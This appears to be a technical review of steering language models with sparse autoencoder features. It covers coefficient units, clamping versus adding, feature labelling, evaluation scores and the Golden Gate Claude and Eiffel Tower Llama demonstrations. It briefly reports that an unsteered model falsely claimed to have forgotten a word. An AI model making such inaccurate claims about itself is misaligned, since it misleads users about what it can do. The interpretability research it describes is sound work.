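# Steering language models with sparse autoencoder features: coefficient size, side effects and homonyms

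## What feature steering is and how its strength is measured

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by altering the model's internal state while it runs, without changing the prompt or the model's weights. A second, much smaller network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides a learned catalogue of the model's internal patterns, called features. A researcher picks a feature that seems to represent, for example, a bridge or mistakes in computer code, and raises or lowers its value as the model processes text. Most people who have heard of the technique know it from Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a steered chatbot that the company put online for 24 hours in May 2024.

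Researchers use feature steering both to control a model and to check their own understanding of it, since strengthening a feature that represents bridges should make the model talk about bridges. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out that this double role places heavy demands on steering, and both uses suffer when steering changes more than its target. Any unintended change is a side effect, whether a loss of fluency, a shift in some unrelated behaviour, or an effect on related words or other meanings of the same word. For example, steering meant for the bank of a river may also affect the bank that lends money. The extent of these side effects depends heavily on the strength of the steering, and the number used to express that strength has different meanings in different papers.

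### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer uses it to compute an update, then adds the update to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that many steering studies use, has 32 layers and a residual stream of about four thousand numbers per token.

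Feature steering relies on the fact that layers add to the residual stream and do not overwrite it. A researcher can therefore add a vector to the stream too, and later layers process it just as they process the contribution of any earlier layer.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic paper behind the bridge demonstration, bases the choice of what to add to the activations on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a meaningful concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and that moving further along that direction means more of the concept. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of four thousand dimensions has room for only four thousand directions at exact right angles to one another, but an enormous number fit if the angles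 can be off by ten degrees or so.

The drawback is that feature directions overlap. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found cosines of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24 among three features of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. If two directions of length one have a cosine of 0.24, a push of 10 units along the first also moves the stream 2.4 units along the second. In ordinary operation, the small overlaps seldom add up to much because any one token involves few concepts. But a steering push is usually larger than anything that occurs naturally, and the unintended movement along other directions grows in proportion.

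Superposition also explains why researchers do not steer single neurons. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, probably because each concept is spread over a combination of neurons. Researchers therefore have to find a concept's direction before they can steer it.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

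An SAE finds candidate directions by learning to rewrite the stream as a short sum. It has two parts. The encoder takes the residual vector h at one layer and computes an activation for every feature i:

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector, bᵢ a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from these activations:

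ĥ = b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, which is what the feature contributes to the rebuilt vector when it is active. Training minimises a sum of two penalties:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activations and drives most of them to zero on any given token, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse". Templeton and colleagues multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without making the SAE any sparser. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

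*LangFIR* (2026) describes the two other common ways to enforce sparsity. A Top-K SAE keeps only the K largest activations, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold below which an activation counts as zero. Steering uses the decoder, which works the same way in all of these designs.

An SAE's middle layer is wider than its input, whereas a traditional autoencoder's is narrower. The public SAEs that Ronge and colleagues used for Llama have about 32,000 features per layer, eight times the width of the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

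By that last figure, up to a third of the variance may lie outside what the SAE's features capture. Some specific concepts also lack features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. It therefore seems better to treat features as useful directions that a training procedure happened to find than as a complete inventory of what the model represents. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) similarly treats an SAE as a set of unlabelled linear probes (simple detectors that each measure one direction).

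### Adding and clamping

There are two main ways to push a feature. In additive steering one adds a fixed multiple of the decoder direction to the stream:

h' = h + αd

The number α is the coefficient. It stays the same whatever the feature was doing beforehand. In clamping one forces the feature's activation to a chosen value v. Templeton and colleagues do this by first splitting the stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, h = ĥ + error. They change one activation inside the reconstruction, from its current value a to v, and put the error back untouched. Everything except the changed feature cancels, which leaves

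h' = h + (v − a)d

So clamping is also an addition, but its size depends on the text. The table compares adding 5 with clamping at 5 for a feature whose decoder direction has length one.

| Activation before steering (a) | Vector added when α = 5 | Level after adding | Vector added when v = 5 | Level after clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5d | 5 | +5d | 5 |
| 1 | +5d | 6 | +4d | 5 |
| 12 | +5d | 17 | −7d | 5 |

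The two methods have the same effect when the feature is inactive. If its activation is already 1, clamping amplifies it slightly less than addition does. If its activation is 12, clamping suppresses it, even though the researcher chose a positive number and may well have wanted to amplify the concept. Duan (2026) chose additive steering for this reason in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. The study tests whether steering has the same effect across texts, and an intervention that amplifies the feature in some texts and suppresses it in others would spoil that measurement.

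The reversal can happen only when the clamp is inside the feature's natural range. Templeton and colleagues typically clamped features well outside it, at 5 or 10 times the highest activation they had observed, so no ordinary text could start above the target. They also clamped features to negative values. The encoder never produces these, but one can still subtract a multiple of d.

Ronge and colleagues also use the term clamping, but as they describe it, they multiply the feature's existing output by the coefficient and add the result, which gives h' = h + c·a·d. With a coefficient of 2, a feature at 1 goes to 3 and a feature at 12 goes to 36. Taken literally, this leaves an inactive feature inactive however large the coefficient, so it differs from the other two operations in the one case where they give the same result.

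In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) raise one activation by a chosen amount. Their formula then passes on only the decoder's output, which leaves out the reconstruction error. Such an intervention alters the stream even at a coefficient of zero, because the model now runs on the SAE's approximation of its state. Some of the damage seen after steering may therefore come from the approximation rather than the feature.

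### What a coefficient of 5 means

The strength of a steering coefficient depends on its unit. Suppose a paper reports steering with a coefficient of 2, where the feature's highest recorded activation is 4, its decoder direction has length 1, and the residual stream at that layer typically has length 16. If the unit is the feature's maximum activation, the added vector has length 8, half the length of the stream. If the unit is the decoder direction itself, the added vector has length 2, and a reader might see no effect. If the coefficient is a multiple of the stream's length, the added vector has length 32, which is 16 times as long as in the previous case and twice as long as the stream, and the output will very likely be gibberish.

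Templeton and colleagues measure steering strength in multiples of a feature's maximum activation over the SAE's training data, and mostly use values between −10 and 10. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically breaks down and repeats a single token. They were surprised that interesting effects usually required values outside the range seen in the data. They suspect this is because related features normally fire together, so a feature steered alone needs a larger value to make up for the others. The magnitude needed to elicit interesting behaviour also varied from feature to feature, so even within one paper, steering two features at 5× does not mean the output is affected equally strongly.

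Duan multiplies the raw decoder direction by a coefficient α, fixed at 1. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) does the same with α fixed at 5. Arad and colleagues multiply a steering factor by the largest activation that any feature reaches on the prompt, so their unit changes with the prompt. *CorrSteer* (2025) sets the coefficient to the feature's average activation over examples the model got right, which leaves no coefficient to tune and keeps the steering strength near the feature's natural scale.

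Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen set the range of their coefficients according to the length of the residual stream, which varies widely between models. At the layers they steered, the average length was about 1577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, so they swept coefficients up to 1000, 400 and 10 respectively. A coefficient of 10 is 29% of the stream's length in the Llama model but 0.6% in the Qwen model. Steering would therefore seem to do nothing if a setting were carried over from Llama to Qwen, and to destroy the model if one were carried over from Qwen to Llama, but either result would reflect only the difference in scale.

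The nearest thing to a common unit for steering strength is the coefficient as a fraction of the stream's length, but that length varies from token to token. In the Qwen model it averaged 1577 over the prompt but only about 840 over the answer, so a coefficient of 1000 is less than two thirds of the stream's length in the prompt and more than all of it in the answer. Steering with several features at once also changes the strength, because their vectors add. The three Qwen directions above sum to a vector of length 1.91, so a joint coefficient of −500 pushes nearly as hard as −1000 on a single feature. Comparing one feature at 500 with three features at 500 therefore partly compares a smaller push with a larger one.

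Steering vectors of equal length can also differ in effect, because later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. Converting units removes an artificial source of disagreement between studies, but real differences such as this one remain.

### Which tokens receive the push

The formulas describe steering at a single token, so a study must also choose which tokens to steer. Templeton and colleagues clamp at every position of every input. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steer both the prompt and the answer, including the chat-formatting tokens. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* steers only the answer. *CorrSteer* does nearly the same but starts at the last token of the prompt, because the vector at that position produces the first word of the reply. Duan steers only the final token of a 48-token passage, then measures how the logits and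 the later features shift, without generating any text.

The choice of which tokens to steer matters because transformer layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Steering the prompt makes the model work from an altered version of the question, while steering only the answer changes the reply but leaves the question intact. The number of tokens matters too, since steering one token is a far smaller intervention than steering each of several hundred by the same amount. Two studies can therefore use the same feature, layer and unit and still run quite different experiments if they steer different tokens.

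### Labels, and what they are claims about

An SAE produces numbered directions, called features, with no descriptions of what they represent. Because there are tens of thousands or millions of features, another language model usually writes the descriptions. It typically reads the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and writes a short description, such as "mentions of coffee and related terms". A model then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will fire on other passages, and the description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

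Every step of the labelling procedure concerns the model's input. A perfect score would show that the description accurately predicts when the feature fires. Ronge and colleagues stress that the procedure does not test what happens when somebody forces the feature to fire. Templeton and colleagues concede that a feature might respond reliably to something and still have no function.

Their own work on one feature shows how to support a label with evidence of both what activates the feature and how it affects the model's output. The feature fired on a misspelt variable name in a short Python program. The team found that it also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. This evidence supported the label "errors in code" well, but they said explicitly that it established nothing about behaviour. They then clamped the feature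 to a high value on a correct program, and the model reported an error message that did not exist. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value on a faulty program, the model predicted the output that the program would have given without the fault.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that a label based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly describes when the feature is normally active, which may differ from what its direction does across the full range of coefficients. The labels are also not very stable. When the researchers blindly relabelled a feature they had called "AI self-disclaimer", using the same samples, they got two further labels.

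One can also label a feature from the output side. The logit lens takes the decoder direction, applies the model's final normalisation step (LN) and multiplies the result by the output matrix U:

ℓ(d) = Uᵀ · LN(d)

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the direction would promote most if it went straight to the output. Arad and colleagues use the top 20 to describe what a feature does. Shu and colleagues report that such descriptions look more promising for controlling what a model writes than descriptions drawn from the text that activates a feature. A weakness of the method is that it skips all the layers between the point of steering and the output, and those layers may change the direction's effect. Researchers have long found the lens hard to interpret at early layers, although Arad and colleagues found features with sensible token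 lists as early as the first two layers. They also score each feature separately on how well its token list matches the text that activates it and how well the list matches what steering promotes, and few features score high on both.

### Scoring steered text

Measuring whether steering worked takes more than one score, because the easiest way to get a concept into the text also ruins the text. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) have a language model grade each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether the concept is present, whether the answer still responds to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. They combine the grades with a harmonic mean, which a single low grade lowers more than it would an ordinary average. An unsteered answer that ignores the concept might earn 0, 2 and 2, which gives an ordinary average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean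 of 0. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a harmonic mean of 1.5. Wu and colleagues choose the best coefficient for each concept on one half of the test instructions and report the score on the other half, so that a coefficient that did well by chance does not inflate the reported score.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* asks its judge only whether the steered text is more or less related to the label than the unsteered text, on a scale of 1 to 5 where 3 means no difference. The score doesn't include fluency, so a method could do well on it and badly on *AxBench*.

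Some measures take less computation because they don't need a judge. For concept presence, Arad and colleagues count how often a feature's top logit-lens tokens appear in the output. For repetition, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen flag any answer that is shorter than 20 characters, repeats one word six or more times in a row, or contains a run of at least 21 identical characters. This rule misses loops of whole phrases, so they also measure word diversity, the number of distinct words divided by the total, and compare it with that of the unsteered answers to the same prompts.

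The last common measure is likelihood, which is calculated by feeding the steered text to the unsteered model and averaging how improbable each token is under that model. Nonsense is usually improbable, but so is a fluent recipe that keeps returning to the Golden Gate Bridge, because the unsteered model would never have written it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found in their own data that text with a genuine change of style tended to score worse. A strict limit on improbability can therefore exclude cases in which steering succeeded.

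## Demonstrations with a single feature: the Golden Gate Bridge and the Eiffel Tower

The best-known results in feature steering did not include scores of this kind. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published short exchanges with Claude 3 Sonnet, each with one feature clamped, and later that week Anthropic put *Golden Gate Claude* online. Eighteen months later, an open reproduction with an Eiffel Tower feature added the missing measurements.

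### How the team found the bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues found the feature by giving the model a single prompt, "The Golden Gate Bridge", and listing the features most active on "Bridge". The top one, number 31164353 in the largest SAE, fires on mentions of this particular bridge. The next four fire on the word "bridge" in several languages, on phrases containing "Golden Gate", on the word "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, and on the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. These five features overlap in content, and the team steered only the first.

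The team also found this feature using a picture of the bridge, although the SAE had learned from text alone. Many features fire on almost any image, so the team discarded those that also fired on a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature ranked first among the rest. It was also the most active feature, on average, for the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Russian, Korean and Greek.

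To see what else activates the feature, the team had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the feature's description for about a thousand activations. The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks, and similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The researchers did not know why, but a weak activation might reflect the model's lower confidence that the concept is present, a loose connection between the text and the concept, or interference from overlapping directions.

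The features whose decoder directions are closest to the bridge feature's represent places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are less similar, and features for tourist regions abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, are less similar still. Because neighbouring directions overlap, part of what a steered model writes may come from these other features.

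### What the steered model wrote

Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The public version behaved similarly. According to Anthropic, it would advise a user with $10 to spend it on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it would write a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Simon Willison, a software developer who tried Anthropic's demo while it was online, asked for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", with a remark about the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables".

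Anthropic described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That fairly describes what the researchers did, since they changed one feature and left the prompt and the weights alone, but the effect on the output was very broad. Anthropic's announcement says that the bridge came up in replies to most queries, relevant or not, and warns users to expect jarring behaviour. It gives no clamp value for the public version, so the figure of 10 can be attributed only to the example in the paper.

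Other features needed quite different values. In one experiment, the team asked the model to forget a word. A transformer cannot do this while the word is still in its context, but the unsteered model claimed that it had. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the team clamped it to 2 times its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. The team also clamped a feature related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, and the model alternated between racist tirades and condemnations of itself for writing them. The tirades matched the feature's label, but the self-condemnation was an unintended side effect, which the researchers found unnerving.

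These experiments are good evidence of a causal link between the features and the output. The researchers had described each feature from the texts that activate it, then forced it on in texts where it was inactive, and the output changed as the description suggested. That would be hard to explain if the later layers made no use of the feature's direction. Templeton and colleagues say they wanted to establish this link, not to improve steering.

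The experiments are much weaker evidence that a particular feature is the only cause of a behaviour, since steering with different features can evidently produce the same behaviour. Clamping a feature for transit infrastructure to 5 times its maximum also made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have, and steering with a feature for openness and honesty also made it reveal the forgotten word.

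We also can't work out how often steering works from a set of successful examples without knowing how many features, prompts and clamp values the team tried without success. The same problem affects the paper's small comparison with simpler steering vectors. The team made these vectors by subtracting the model's average activity on a few negative examples from its average activity on a few positive ones. The simpler vectors worked about as well as the features in two cases and failed in five. But the team had picked all seven cases because feature steering had already worked in them, so the comparison could not include a case where only the simpler vectors worked. The researchers expect that simpler vectors may do as well or better with more examples.

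The exchanges also do not show what else changed, such as whether the model had become worse at arithmetic or more willing to answer dangerous questions. Finding that out requires tests on tasks unrelated to bridges.

### An Eiffel Tower feature in Llama

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to repeat the demonstration with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and to measure the result. He knew of no earlier public reproduction. He took his features from Neuronpedia, a website where researchers share SAEs and anyone can steer models with them.

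SAEs were available for seven of the model's 32 layers, and a search found 19 features that clearly referred to the Eiffel Tower. Louapre chose layer 15, near the middle. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular input tokens, and features in late layers tend to activate just before the model writes particular tokens, so he expected the middle layers to hold the more abstract concept. Templeton and colleagues had also steered at the middle layer. Layer 15 had only one clear candidate, feature 21576, with a maximum recorded activation of 4.77.

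In all the passages that activate this feature most strongly, it peaks on the last token of "Eiffel". Its logit-lens tokens look unrelated to the tower and include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", all with very low scores. Anyone choosing features by their promoted tokens would probably have overlooked this one, yet steering with it made the model write about the tower. Presumably the layers after layer 15, which the logit lens skips, turn the direction into the relevant words.

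Louapre first tried the feature by hand on Neuronpedia, adding a multiple of its direction, and found that the right coefficient depended on the prompt. When he asked "Who are you?", a coefficient of 8 made the model describe itself as a large metal structure, while 11 produced repetitive gibberish. When he asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, except perhaps a slight preference for French food, while 11 made the model clearly mention the tower.

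### The search for a coefficient

To look for a good compromise, Louapre ran the model on 50 general instructions at a range of coefficients. He chose the range by measuring the length of the residual stream, which in this model grows roughly in line with the layer number and is about 15 at layer 15. An added vector much longer than that would swamp what the model had computed.

He scored the answers with the three *AxBench* grades for concept, instruction and fluency, using the open model GPT-OSS as the judge. He also tracked three measures that take less compute: how improbable the answer was under the unsteered model, how many three-word sequences repeated, and whether the word "eiffel" appeared. The table gives the results in all three units of strength. The last row converts the range Anthropic had often used, 5 to 10 times the maximum.

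| Coefficient | Share of the stream's typical length | Multiple of the maximum activation | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Below 0.33 | Below about 1 | Almost the same as without steering |
| 5 to 10 | 0.33 to 0.67 | About 1 to 2 | The tower appears, and fluency and relevance fall abruptly |
| Above 10 | Above 0.67 | Above about 2 | The tower disappears again, and the text decays into runs such as "E E E E" |
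| 24 to 48 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 5 to 10 | Gibberish |

The change came at coefficients of about 7 to 9, or roughly half the stream's typical length. Louapre settled on 8.5, where the harmonic mean of the three grades peaked. Choosing by their ordinary average would have meant not steering, because the grades at 8.5 were about 0.75, 1.5 and 1.0, an average of 1.08, while the unsteered model averaged about 1.33.

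That peak is only approximate. The curve was very noisy because each grade can take only three values and answers to different prompts varied widely. By the formula Louapre uses, a difference between two groups of 50 answers is statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.4 standard deviations. The sweep therefore shows roughly which coefficients are useful, but it is poor evidence that 8.5 is better than 8 or 9.

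Louapre then tested 8.5, the best coefficient he could find, on 400 new instructions with longer answers. The average grades were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, and the average harmonic mean was 0.44 out of 2. A plain instruction to mention the tower, without steering, scored 1.67. Each answer's harmonic mean is either zero or at least 1, so an average of 0.44 implies that at least 56% of the steered answers ignored the tower, ignored the instruction or were not fluent. Louapre elsewhere puts the share of such failures at about 20%, which is too low for this version and presumably refers to the improved ones below.

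The judge may account for some of the failures. Louapre found that it applied the concept rather literally and sometimes gave no credit for a mention of Paris or of a large metal structure. The judge's concept grade correlated at only 0.45 with the presence of the word "eiffel", partly because an answer can allude to the tower without naming it.

It is still unclear why Claude 3 Sonnet stayed coherent at 10 times the feature's maximum activation when Llama broke down at little more than twice. Measuring in multiples of the maximum may be part of the reason. In Llama, the feature's maximum is already about a third of the stream's length. If the bridge feature's maximum were a much smaller share in Claude, 10 times that could be a comparatively modest push. Templeton and colleagues rescale the stream so that its average squared length equals its number of dimensions, but they do not publish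 the model's size, so outsiders can't calculate this share. The model's size could also matter directly, as could the choice of feature.

### Clamping compared with adding

Since Anthropic had clamped its feature, Louapre tried clamping too. He kept the value of 8.5 and ran the same 400 instructions. The model mentioned the tower more often, and its grades for fluency and following the instruction did not fall. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that adding worked better than clamping on Google's Gemma 2 models, with average scores of 0.165 and 0.088.

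If Louapre's clamp works like Anthropic's, clamping differs from adding only where the feature is already active, which here means after the text has mentioned the tower. On the last token of "Eiffel", the feature may already be near 4.77, so adding 8.5 would raise it to about 13, a level at which the model breaks down if every token receives it. Clamping would hold it at 8.5. Louapre suggests avoiding such high activations as one possible benefit, but that should make the answers more fluent, and the improvement was in the concept grade.

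He also suggests that the model contains features that counteract the steering, producing outputs such as "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually I'm not". He thinks clamping might counteract whatever causes the retraction, but he has not tested this. It isn't obvious how this would work, since the other features can still change when one is clamped.

The conflict with the Gemma result may simply come from differences in experimental setup. Louapre tested one feature that he had picked by hand, while Wu and colleagues averaged over 500 concepts with automatic labels at each of four layers. A single feature can easily show the opposite of the average result. Louapre also compared the methods only at a strength of 8.5, which he had tuned for adding, whereas Wu and colleagues tried 14 multiples of each feature's maximum activation. Their answers stopped at 128 tokens, while his ran to 512. If clamping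 helps by preventing a build-up after repeated mentions of the concept, long answers would show the benefit more clearly.

Model size alone does not seem to explain how well clamping works. Clamping did better on the larger Gemma model than on the smaller one, which fits with its success on Claude. But the larger Gemma model has 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and Llama has 8 billion, so size can hardly explain why the results on those two models differ.

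*Steering LLMs?*, a later study of the same 9-billion-parameter model, suggests that the choice of feature matters more than the choice of operation. It used clamping throughout, with a strength chosen separately for each feature. It reports that randomly chosen features scored about as badly as those in the original benchmark, while features selected and labelled with the help of human-tagged forum posts scored far higher. So clamping can work on Gemma with a good feature. The study did not test adding with the same features, so it doesn't settle which operation is better. It also presents choosing a separate strength for each feature as a departure from the benchmark, but Wu and colleagues say they too chose the strength separately for each concept.

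Louapre improved the results further with two changes unrelated to the feature. He lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.5, which made the model's word choices less random, and he applied a mild penalty to tokens that had already appeared. Repetition fell and fluency rose, without weakening the concept in the output. Wu and colleagues had decided against such a penalty because ordinary users seldom set one. The penalty also makes scores harder to compare across studies, because it removes repetition, a symptom of oversteering, without changing how strongly the model is steered.

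### Steering several Eiffel Tower features at once

Even with these changes, the concept grade stayed well below its maximum of 2. This may be because the model represents the Eiffel Tower with many features, and turning up only one of them creates a pattern of activity that never occurs naturally. Templeton and colleagues had suspected something similar when they found that single features needed such high values. If so, steering several related features together should have introduced the concept with less damage.

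Louapre tested this with two features, from layers 15 and 19, and then with eight, from layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. Eight coefficients have too many possible combinations to try them all, so he used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next combination. Each trial was one answer to one prompt. When the harmonic mean was zero, it gave the search no guidance, so he added a small term that favoured moderately improbable, non-repetitive answers.

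Fluency and instruction-following improved a little, the concept grade fell slightly, and the harmonic mean of the three grades ended up just above that of the single clamped feature. The optimisation target partly explains this trade-off. Fluency and instruction-following tend to rise together (their correlation was 0.8), so a search that maximises the harmonic mean can raise both by letting the concept grade fall somewhat.

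Louapre suggests that the search may have missed the best combination because the scores were so noisy, or that the features may be redundant, so that steering one already has most of the effect of steering the others. Several of the same passages appear among the strongest activations of the layer-15 and layer-19 features, which is some evidence for redundancy. Redundancy would also make sense because a vector added at layer 15 normally stays in the residual stream and could activate the layer-19 feature without that feature being steered directly. Louapre proposes to check this by recording how the features in later layers respond during steering.

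## Coefficient sweeps: what changes as the push grows

Louapre's sweep covered a single feature, and its useful coefficients lay in a narrow band between those that had almost no effect and those that produced gibberish. Two short calculations help explain why such bands are narrow, one based on how a model turns logits into probabilities and the other on how it rescales the residual stream. They don't predict what a model will write inside the band, where larger sweeps have found behaviour that a feature's label does not suggest.

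### Odds and the length of the stream

A model computes a token's probability by raising e to the power of its logit and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary. Adding a fixed amount to one logit therefore multiplies that token's odds, meaning the probability that it comes next divided by the probability that it does not. If the push adds g logits per unit of coefficient and leaves every other logit alone, then

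odds(α) = odds(0) · e^(gα)

The table follows a token that starts at a probability of 0.001 and gains 0.1 logits per unit.

| Coefficient | Logits added | Odds multiplied by | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 12 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 5 | 148 | 0.13 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 1,808 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 10 | 22,026 | 0.96 |

The first 25 units add about one percentage point, and the next 50 add more than 60. A researcher who tested only 25 and 100 would see the feature have almost no effect at 25 and dominate the output at 100, but would miss how the effect grows between them.

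A push usually raises the logits of many tokens at different rates, and the fastest-growing token eventually becomes the most likely, however rare it was at the start. If a second token starts at a probability of 0.00001 but gains 0.15 logits per unit of coefficient, it overtakes the first at a coefficient of about 92. The probability of a word that expresses the intended concept can therefore rise and then fall as the coefficient grows. This is one way a model can go from talking about a concept to repeating a single token.

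*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) develops a theory of these curves for steering vectors built from sets of example contexts. It predicts that off-target tokens start to become less likely while tokens of the target concept are still becoming more likely. This is a reason to use a stronger push than the weakest one that has any effect, provided the model can still write properly.

The odds calculation is only a local approximation. It assumes that every unit of coefficient adds the same number of logits, which is reasonable for a small push and wrong for a large one. The layers between the point of steering and the output do not respond in proportion, and they also rescale the stream to a standard length before they read it. If the push is at right angles to the stream h, and r is the coefficient divided by the length of h, then for a decoder direction of length one

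‖h + αd‖ = ‖h‖ · √(1 + r²)

The rescaling divides by this larger length, so everything else in the stream shrinks, including the model's record of the question and of the sentence it is writing. This other content keeps 89% of its former size at r = 0.5, 71% at r = 1 and 45% at r = 2. The push levels off, because it can never make up more than the whole of the rescaled vector. If the stream in the example above had a length of 100, the ten logits at a coefficient of 100 would shrink to about seven.

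Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's measurements of a single feature in Qwen3-1.7B fit this formula closely. The calculated columns below assume a stream of length 830.

| Coefficient | r | Calculated growth in length | Measured growth | Calculated cosine with the original stream | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | 0.60 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| −1000 | 1.20 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
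| −1500 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.07 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

A length of 830 is far below the average of 1577 they report for the prompt. They attribute the difference to shorter vectors in the model's answers, although they measured the ratios at prompt positions. A few very long prompt vectors would also explain it, since these would greatly raise the average length but barely affect the average ratio.

Positive coefficients of the same size gave almost identical figures (1.18 at +500 and 1.58 at +1000), but the texts were quite different. The length of a push gives some idea of how much it disturbs the model, but one has to steer at many strengths and read the output to find out what the model does instead.

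### The steering grid

Researchers commonly check a feature's label by steering that feature alone, at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat this check as one cell of a larger grid. The rows are what is steered (a single feature, several features together, or a random direction) and the columns are coefficients. They tested parts of this grid on Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, scaling the coefficients to the norm of each model's residual stream.

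Their test case was the narrow vocabulary that small chat models use to answer open-ended questions, such as what fascinates them. In Qwen, about 82% of 2,000 answers to such questions contained at least one of eight words like "consciousness" and "reality", compared with 0.3% of answers to practical requests. The researchers ranked features by how much more active they were in answers that used this vocabulary, and labelled each feature based on the answers that activated it most. Most of the steering experiments used three introspective prompts and three practical ones, which asked for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a flat tyre.

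One Qwen feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active in answers where the model denied having thoughts or emotions. The researchers asked the model eight questions about its nature, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times at each of five coefficients. In the table, an answer counts as intact if it never repeats a run of five words and more than 60% of its words are distinct.

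| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers flagged as repetitive or too short | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Word diversity relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Intact answers | 29% | 90% | 93% | 13% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer with both positive and negative pushes. If the direction simply stood for disclaimers, a positive push should not have reduced them. At +500 the model described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection", and the rate of introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per hundred. At +1000 it repeated the same vocabulary in a loop.

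The researchers read this as a second mode of the same feature. That reading is uncertain because only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were intact (bottom rows of the table). The rest drifted into repeating phrases about pondering the nature of thought. The change of voice is real, but it may be an early stage of the breakdown at +1000 rather than a separate, stable behaviour.

A Gemma feature with a similar label gave a cleaner result. Without steering, 97.2% of Gemma's answers to the three introspective prompts contained a disclaimer, and 5.6% used a collective "we". At −200, all 36 answers used "we" and 61.1% still contained a disclaimer, so steering added "we" to the disclaimers more often than it replaced them. The text was still mostly ordinary and readable, with word diversity at 0.98 of the unsteered level and 89% of the answers intact.

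Each case has a different weakness as evidence against a label. Gemma's text is clean, but the switch to a new voice occurs under a negative push. When a behaviour is suppressed, the model has to produce something else in its place, so a new voice does not contradict a label that describes what the feature promotes. In Qwen, a positive push removed the labelled behaviour, which does contradict the label, but most of that text was damaged.

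### Three shapes of response

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added two more Qwen features to show how the curve of a real switch differs from other curves. For these features, they counted the answers across all six prompts that contained any of the eight philosophical words.

| Feature label | Measure | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans creating art | Philosophical words | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
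| | Flagged answers | 6.9% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% | 5.6% |
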